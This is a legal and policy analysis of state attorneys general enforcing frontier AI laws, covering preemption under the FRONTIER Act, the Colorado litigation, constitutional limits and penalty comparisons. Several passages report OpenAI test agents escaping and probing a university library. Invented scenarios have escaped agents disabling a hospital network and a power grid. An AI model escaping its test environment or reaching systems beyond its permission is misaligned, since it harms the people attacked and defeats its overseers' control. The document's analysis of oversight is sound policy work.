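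Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, but the task force doesn't need that authority to ask a court to strike a law down. The threat to funding could work without a court if a legislature decides an AI law isn't worth the lost money.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC can't preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and a judge would still have to find an actual conflict.

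Political pressure may have mattered more. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026, saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and it may not have been the only reason the bill failed.

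As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling, though the Justice Department had gone to court over Colorado's law.

### Colorado's standstill

Colorado's original law, Senate Bill 24-205, concerned AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier models. It would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff, alleging that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's account, describes this as the kind of challenge the December order contemplated.

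On 27 April the court issued a short order that the parties had jointly requested. It has three main terms:

- The attorney general won't begin enforcement, including investigations, over violations of the 2024 law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.
- xAI must file that request within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts the rules that implement the law.
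- All other deadlines in the case are on hold.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Instead, companies must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The main requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice.

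As of 26 October, Colorado hadn't adopted its final rules, so xAI's 28 days to file hadn't started. If the state adopts them on 1 January, xAI can wait until 29 January to file. If the court then rules on 29 April, the protected period will run through 13 May. Jones Walker describes the protection as depending on when a violation occurs, so the attorney general apparently couldn't act against a company for breaking the law in February, even if the court later ruled for Colorado.

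The lawsuit suggests that a developer can gain months of freedom from enforcement without winning anything in court. It doesn't fully explain Colorado's retreat, though, because legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025. It also doesn't directly test the frontier laws, since they don't regulate discrimination.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress, unlike the president, could preempt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but by that November Republicans were trying again (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposes preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call (2026),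 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought its safety rules were the best yet proposed, but that its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*).

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and on 23 July introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has not become law. The bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Unlike the preemption in the June draft, this would have no time limit.

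The word "new" is ambiguous. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, but a ban on *enforcing* state requirements would make little sense if it exempted every existing one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also reports that, according to Trahan's office, Congress would be federalizing the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

| State power | Would the bill as introduced displace it? | Reason |
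|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and risk reports (enacted) | Probably | They disclose catastrophic risk |
| Annual audits (enacted in Illinois) | Probably | The bill covers outside audits |
| Critical safety incident reports (enacted) | Probably | The bill covers incident reporting |
| Risk assessment before training (announced in New Mexico) | Yes | It is a disclosure to a state |
| Alerts from data-center owners (announced in New Mexico) | Probably not, unless the owner also develops AI | The bill covers reports by developers |
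| Repayment of response costs (announced in New Mexico) | Probably not | Paying for damage isn't disclosure, auditing or reporting |
| Consumer-protection and public nuisance suits (existing law) | Mostly not | The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers |

The bill also preserves state rules on protecting minors, on how state governments buy and use AI, and on companies and people who use AI systems. States could apply consumer-protection law to the use of AI, but could not use it to set requirements for how developers train, test or release models.

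Whether the ban would reach California's case against OpenAI could depend on the remedy. It probably wouldn't reach an injunction ordering OpenAI to isolate its tests, because that order wouldn't concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. If a judge instead ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor, the company could argue that the order imposed a new audit obligation. California would reply that the judge was only enforcing a general law.

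### What attorneys general would get in return

The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and to sue over violations, even in states like Alabama that have no frontier law. Courts could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 200 days late could owe $200 million under the federal bill, compared with probably at most $1 million under California's law.

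Attorneys general could also ask for an injunction, which the penalty clauses in the state frontier laws don't mention. The bill would fill two gaps in those laws by letting penalties apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and by counting a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody. The developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control after it had reason to believe one had happened. But the bill doesn't define the term, so OpenAI might dispute whether it covered the probes of the University of New Mexico's digital library.

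The annual compliance audit would closely resemble Illinois's. A federally licensed "independent verification organization" would also check developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove anything first. State attorneys general who had opted in would get a redacted copy and could ask the department to review the redactions.

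A licensed organization would be immune from suits over a catastrophe, under both state and federal law, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A state therefore couldn't recover its cleanup costs from an organization that had carelessly approved a dangerous developer.

Federal officials would have priority in court. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the US attorney general before suing. The state couldn't sue if the US attorney general had already sued over the same violations, and a later federal suit would stop the state's case. The state's case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own suit and settle it cheaply, leaving the state with nothing to pursue under the bill.

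States would also have no part in the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the US attorney general could sue to enforce the suspension, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would provide no way for states to recover their response costs or money for their residents, so it would replace the states' disclosure and audit rules but not the powers New Mexico needs to recover the costs of an incident.

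### A ceiling or a floor

The introduced bill would set a ceiling in its three areas, so states couldn't require more than Congress did. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. This would set a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

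Under a floor, someone has to decide which law is stronger, and that can be difficult. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than the bill's 72 hours. But if another state required reports within 24 hours only when somebody is hurt, its law would have a shorter deadline than the bill and cover fewer incidents. Courts could reach different answers depending on whether they compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and until they decided, the developer would have to guess which reports it owed.

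Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. He argues that conflicting definitions and duties cost smaller businesses the most and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, but this relies on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption.

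Schruers's argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for the frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects, and a small company could struggle to follow them all. The three frontier laws, by contrast, have nearly identical definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The argument would be stronger for the frontier laws if 20 more states added their own audits and deadlines.

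Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, told the same panel that states can test ideas for Congress to build on. He objected to a three-year ban on state rules, the length set in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, since only another act of Congress could end its ban.

The attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 24 September wanted federal rules that would still let states set stricter ones. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), Keith Ellison insists that legislation must not preempt state regulation and must give state attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules. His office counts 26 signatories, as does EFE's list. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the signatories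 a share of the enforcement but preempt some of their states' laws. Trahan's revision would come closer to what they asked for.

Illinois's frontier law avoids conflict with federal rules by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard. If Congress required developers to report the same incidents within the same 72 hours, a developer could satisfy Illinois by following the federal rule. Preemption would take the decision to accept a federal rule away from the state, but this provision keeps Illinois's law in force, and a weaker federal rule wouldn't qualify. For incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services can similarly designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that standard instead. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California's law, so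 the state's attorney general can still seek a penalty.

Congress seems unlikely to settle the matter before the new year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December, but that he hasn't endorsed Trahan's changes and she may go ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats aren't enough to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.

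The annual defense bill is the other possible route, because Congress nearly always passes it and members try to attach unrelated measures. Supporters of preemption failed to get their language into it in 2025. Lau and colleagues describe members trying in November 2026 to add AI language about chip exports, not state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring also expected possible action on chips in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress hadn't finished the bill by the start of December.

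### Regulating a laboratory in another state

Even if Congress does nothing, developers can argue that the Constitution itself limits what a state can require of them. One objection starts from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long read it as restricting states too, even where Congress hasn't acted. The argument runs like this:

1. A state may not control commerce that takes place wholly in other states.
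2. A developer may train a model in Texas, using staff in California.
3. If New Mexico requires a filing before training starts, it controls what happens in Texas and California.
4. New Mexico's requirement is therefore unconstitutional.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder to challenge a state law for controlling conduct in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Farmers argued that California was in effect regulating farms outside its borders. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that would make state laws almost automatically invalid if they control conduct elsewhere. By a narrower margin, it also rejected the farmers' claim that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed the benefits to California.

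The first premise still has some force after *Ross*. California's law applied to pork sold in California, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A frontier law that covers models sold or used in the state closely resembles the pork law. New Mexico's proposed filing requirement is more vulnerable because a developer would have to file before there was a model to sell. The legislature could reduce the risk by applying the filing duty only to companies that already offer AI models to New Mexicans.

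A developer could still argue that the combined burden is excessive. If all 50 states required a filing 30 days before training, the waiting periods could run at the same time, so the total delay would be 30 days. Different forms and definitions would add some cost, but not much for a company that spends billions on a model. A state that required its own approval or tests would impose a far heavier burden, since one slow state could hold up a model for the whole country.

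This objection is much weaker against repayment of response costs. If an AI agent shuts down county offices in New Mexico, the state asks only for what it spent on the damage there. Fifty states could each recover their own costs without charging twice for anything. But if 50 states each imposed a $1 million penalty because a developer didn't file before one training run in Texas, the developer would owe $50 million for a single decision. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it occurred and had no effect on the state or its residents. New Mexico could answer that it was punishing the failure to file in New Mexico, but that answer is weaker if the model never affected anyone there.

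### Risk reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts are usually suspicious of laws that compel speech, but they are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products. A developer would argue that a risk report doesn't qualify for this leniency, because estimating whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon requires predicting the future and taking a position on a disputed question. If a court agreed, the state would need a very strong justification for requiring the report.

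Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support the developer. One blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court applied the First Amendment even though those assessments went to the state and not to the public, so a state couldn't avoid the First Amendment problem just by keeping risk reports confidential.

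Both laws, however, pressed companies to judge other people's speech. The court in the second case indicated that requiring businesses to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. An assessment of whether an agent could escape and attack a hospital is about what a product does, much like a safety report on a chemical plant. The developer has a better argument when the assessment covers a chatbot's answers, because those consist of words, though few judges would consider a state's interest in preventing biological attacks weak.

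This objection threatens risk reports most, especially the announced assessment before training, because nearly everything in it would be a forecast. The Illinois audit is somewhat exposed too, because the developer must publish an outsider's criticism of it on its website. Incident reports are less exposed because they mostly contain facts, such as the date and what happened. Repayment of response costs compels no speech. Even if a court struck down every required report, attorneys general could still sue over false claims that a developer chose to make to customers, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

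### Can a New Mexico court hear the case?

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. A company can always be sued in the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters, which for OpenAI are Delaware and California. Elsewhere, the company must have deliberately directed activity at the state, and the claim must arise from or relate to that activity.

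Personal jurisdiction is rarely a problem in a consumer-protection case. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to New Mexicans, so a suit over what ChatGPT told them relates directly to OpenAI's business there. A suit over an escaped agent is harder. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's own conduct must connect it to the state, and that an injured person living there isn't enough. On the reported facts, nobody at OpenAI chose New Mexico as a target. An outside provider hosted the university's collection, so the server may not have been in the state.

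OpenAI's agents sent their requests to a New Mexico university's library, and the state could argue that a company that releases autonomous software chooses whatever the software does. The state could also cite *Ford v. Montana* (2021), in which the Court let a state hear a claim over a car that Ford had first sold elsewhere, because Ford sold the same model extensively in the state. But that comparison is weak because OpenAI hadn't sold its experimental agents to anyone in New Mexico.

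The objection therefore most affects cost recovery and suits for residents' losses, the two powers that the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment threaten least. It matters less to California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, than to any state that OpenAI's agents might reach by accident.

A legislature can fix much of the jurisdiction problem in advance. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a divided Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business there agree to be sued there. New Mexico's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's registration law does not impose this condition, so the legislature would have to add it. It could require every large developer that offers a model in the state to accept suits there over incidents its models cause.

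Otherwise New Mexico could sue OpenAI in California, where jurisdiction isn't in doubt. It would give up a local judge and jury, and it would probably have to limit what it asked for. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penalties, but they hear claims for compensation. A California judge might well consider a claim for New Mexico's cleanup costs but refuse to enforce a penalty for a missed filing.

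## The powers compared on the same four cases

A state that overcomes the federal and constitutional objections still needs a power that applies to the incident. The four cases below and their figures are invented, although the university case closely follows events in New Mexico.

- A developer announces that an outside laboratory checks whether each of its models could help someone make a biological weapon. No laboratory does. The claim reaches 100,000 Californians, and nobody comes to harm.
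- An AI agent escapes from a test and tries to break into a state university's website. It fails, but the university and the state spend $29,000 investigating.
- An escaped agent disables a state hospital network for two weeks. The state spends $8 million restoring it, and 80,000 residents lose an average of $500 each in wages and travel costs, or $40 million in total. Nobody dies.
- An escaped agent cuts off electricity to two million people in winter. Sixty of them die, property damage comes to $3 billion, and the state spends $200 million on the emergency. Either the deaths or the damage would pass the catastrophic-risk threshold.

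The table assumes that the only defendant is a large developer, that all three frontier laws are fully in force, as they will be in 2028, and that Congress hasn't preempted them.

| | False safety claim | Failed attack on a university | Disabled hospital network | Power-grid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How and when does the attorney general find out? | From a whistleblower or, in Illinois, the annual audit; perhaps never | Perhaps from a newspaper months later; within 24 hours of the developer's discovery under New Mexico's announced bill | The outage is obvious at once, but its cause may not be | The blackout is obvious at once; the developer must report within 24 hours of discovering its role if lives are still at risk |
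| What must the state prove to get a frontier-law penalty? (enacted) | The claim was materially false or misleading | The developer broke its own framework | The developer broke its framework or failed to report an injury | The developer broke its framework, reported late or misled the public |
| Maximum frontier-law penalty for one first violation (enacted) | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
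| Maximum penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law (existing law) | $2,500, or $250 million if each reader counts | $2,500 | $2,500, or $200 million if each affected resident counts | $2,500, or $5 billion if each person without power counts |
| Response costs the state could recover (announced in New Mexico) | None to recover | $29,000 or nothing, depending on the bill's definitions | $8 million or nothing, depending on the bill's definitions | $200 million |
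| Residents' losses the attorney general could collect under a frontier law (enacted) | None to collect | None to collect | None of the $40 million | None |
| Who gets the money? | The state; customers might get refunds | The state, and perhaps the university | The state | The state |
| Can a court stop the conduct? (existing law) | Yes | Perhaps | Probably | Probably, but only after the damage |

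### Why a harmless lie could cost more than a cyberattack

The false claim hurts nobody, yet it could lead to a larger penalty than the hospital attack because courts may count each person who heard a misleading statement as a separate violation. California is asking OpenAI for $2,500 per violation (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026), and Florida is asking for up to $10,000 (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). At Florida's rate, a claim that reached 100,000 people could cost up to $1 billion. A judge would almost certainly award much less, but the state would have a strong position in settlement talks.

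The state's main difficulty is finding out that the laboratory doesn't exist. An Illinois auditor would presumably ask for the laboratory's reports and discover that there weren't any. In California or New York, the attorney general might depend on a tip from an employee. Mondaq reports that New York's office has opened a confidential online portal for such tips. Once the office knows, the case is fairly simple, because the developer could hardly argue that it believed in good faith that a nonexistent laboratory was testing its models. A court could order the developer to withdraw the claim.

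### The university and the hospital network

The state could win very little in court over the failed attack on the university. It could seek $1 million under a frontier law, but only if the developer had broken a clear promise in its framework. A judge might also hesitate to order changes after one failed attempt, though a record of 80 similar escapes would help the state.

An early report would help the university more by letting it fix the weakness the agent was looking for, but the enacted laws generally don't require one when nobody is hurt.

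The hospital attack costs the state and its residents $48 million, and a $1 million penalty is about 2% of that. Legislators set the penalty for breaking a duty, not for the damage that follows. Even if the developer also reported late and lied about it, the penalties for all three breaches would total at most $7 million in New York or Illinois.

Whether the state gets its $8 million back could depend on whether even one patient was injured. If New Mexico copied the enacted definition of a critical safety incident and the hospitals moved every patient in time, the attack probably wouldn't qualify. Whether the developer had to report the incident under the enacted laws would also depend on whether a patient was injured.

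A developer can lose control of its agents without noticing, as OpenAI says it did in July. The hospital's technicians might therefore also have to trace the agent themselves before any reporting deadline started.

The residents are worst off, because neither a negligence claim nor a public nuisance suit is likely to replace their lost wages. Florida is seeking damages as well as penalties, under claims that include negligence and strict liability. If its courts allow those claims, other states may learn how much they can recover without a new statute.

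### A catastrophe isn't a violation

Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation of any of the three frontier laws. A developer that followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time would owe no penalty under them, even if 60 people died. If it broke its framework, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, whether or not anyone was hurt.

California's older consumer law could in theory produce $5 billion in penalties, but the state would have to persuade a judge that the unsafe test was an unfair business practice and that each person who lost power was a separate violation. The deaths don't make either argument much easier.

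Cost recovery would work best here, because a loss of control that kills people meets even the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The families of the dead could bring their own negligence claims, and lawyers would be eager to take them. A court could probably bar the developer from repeating the test. But to prevent the first blackout, the attorney general would have needed evidence of the danger beforehand and staff who could understand it.

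### Can attorneys general do this work?

The largest offices, such as California's and New York's, employ hundreds of lawyers, but most of those lawyers defend state agencies or handle other work. A small state may have only a handful of lawyers for all its consumer cases. The California Attorney General's Office lists eight lawyers besides the attorney general on the title page of its complaint against OpenAI. Eight good lawyers can bring a serious case, but OpenAI can afford many more.

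New York's attorney general announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit on 17 November 2026. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI. The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November, about five weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The unit will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report, says California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office is developing its own expertise through an AI oversight program.

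Attorneys general need technical staff as well as lawyers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. To judge whether that is adequate, an office needs someone who can work out what the monitoring system would miss. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model behind the July attack, although the company was still testing it. One imprecise word doesn't prove much, but the distinction matters under the frontier laws, which require a transparency report only when a developer releases a model.

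Attorneys general can consult outside experts. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, consulted specialists at Berkeley and Stanford about his announced bill, KANW reports. But states are competing with AI companies for a small pool of experts. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

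An office also needs the company's records, and experts can't help much without them. California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving the subpoena announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that by then OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A court could order it to produce more, but a small office might not have the staff to keep fighting for documents.

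### Outside lawyers and elections

States can hire private lawyers and pay them a share of whatever they win. Several did this in their 1990s suits against tobacco companies. In 1998, arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion in fees to the private lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas. In 2010, California's Supreme Court allowed such arrangements in public nuisance cases as long as government lawyers stayed in control.

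This would help a small state take on a large developer, but it would also affect which cases the state brought. A law firm might accept a share of a possible $250 million penalty for the false claim, but it wouldn't accept a share of $29,000 for the university. It would earn nothing from an order to make tests safer unless the state paid it some other way. Illinois has a milder version of this problem, because penalties under its frontier law go to the attorney general's own compliance fund, so the office gains more from a fine than from an injunction.

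Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor. Mondaq points out that AI is politically prominent enough to pressure them to act, even where legal standards are still developing. This pressure makes them hard for a company to ignore, but it also favors incidents that voters have heard about, so a blackout would get plenty of attention while a misleading paragraph in a safety framework might get none. Elections can also change an office's priorities. Thirteen new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, and Legal 500 reports that some campaigned on issues such as AI safety.

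Small offices can make up for some of this by joining a multistate group, which lets them use evidence and experts they couldn't afford alone. But coordination doesn't always prevent duplication. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI received at least four separate letters and subpoenas from attorneys general. Answering overlapping questions takes time from the engineers who are supposed to be fixing the problem.

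### One regulator or many enforcers

A specialist agency could hire technical staff permanently, compare incidents at different companies and ask each question once. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September wanted federal oversight of safety testing led by experts in AI model safety, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also asked for a uniform government response to incidents, with public findings the whole industry could learn from.

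The federal government already has the beginnings of such an agency. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But an executive order in June 2026 kept early access to models voluntary, so the center can't demand the developer's records or punish anyone over the hospital attack, even if it understands the attack better than any state attorney general.

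California's legislature has also had doubts about giving technical decisions to a prosecutor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

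The main argument for having many enforcers is that no single official can let a company off. A developer might persuade one regulator that its tests are safe, or wait for a friendlier administration, but it can't easily do either with 50 attorneys general from both parties. California's investigation also revealed losses of control that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Having many enforcers would help less under the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill, because a federal suit could stop a state's case over the same violations.

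CSIS argues instead that states are useful test beds for federal policy. This is only partly convincing for frontier AI, because the same few companies have to follow all the state laws at once. If Illinois's audits make a developer more careful, its models will be safer in New York too, so comparing the two states won't show whether audits work. Illinois could still help Congress by showing whether audits are practical and what they cost.

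The two models can be combined. A specialist agency could test models and investigate incidents, then share its findings with attorneys general, who could still sue. That would suit the hospital attack well, because the state could prove its own costs but would need an expert account of how the agent escaped. It would matter less for the false claim, since any competent lawyer can establish that a laboratory report doesn't exist.

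### Why suits after the event deter too little

In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between lawsuits after an accident and regulation beforehand depends on four things: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

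Lawsuits work well when the company knows more than the government about how to prevent harm. If a developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions itself, so officials don't have to guess them. But this reasoning fails if the harm is greater than the company's assets, because the company can't pay the rest.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets could cause a $50 billion catastrophe. Better isolation of its tests would cost $20 million a year and reduce the annual chance of the catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented too. The expected savings are:

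For everyone: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

For the company: 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million a year.

The isolation is worth $20 million to the public but less to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the state could prove its case only half the time, the company's expected saving would fall to $1 million. A larger damages award wouldn't raise that figure, because the company already expects to lose everything if the state wins.

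This problem is more serious with smaller developers. Alphabet could pay for the hypothetical blackout with part of one year's revenue, while a company with $600 million in revenue probably couldn't. Either could pay the $48 million from the hospital attack, but deterrence is weak there because the laws don't make the developer pay. A legislature could fix that by allowing the state to recover its own costs and its residents' losses. For larger disasters, it could require developers to carry insurance, as federal law does for nuclear power plants, though insurers might not cover a $50 billion loss.

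Audits and early filings can work before any harm occurs. They also give the government information, and its lack of information is Shavell's main reason for preferring lawsuits. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor could have learned this beforehand by asking those researchers. A filing before training would come even earlier, but it would contain only what the developer already suspected and chose to include.

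Advance regulation makes every large developer pay for an audit each year, including those that never have an accident, whereas a lawsuit costs money only when something has gone wrong. With perhaps ten large developers, the total expense is small compared with the value of even a slight reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. Detailed safety rules are riskier. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work. An audit of the developer's own framework mostly avoids that danger but may leave a weak framework in place.

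A company won't necessarily fix a violation once it's found. In the invented example, the developer saves $20 million a year by leaving its tests poorly isolated, so even a guaranteed $1 million penalty wouldn't change its decision. If a New York or Illinois court counted 80 badly isolated tests as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $238 million, which probably would change it. Otherwise the attorney general would do better to take the auditor's findings to a judge and ask for an order to isolate the tests.
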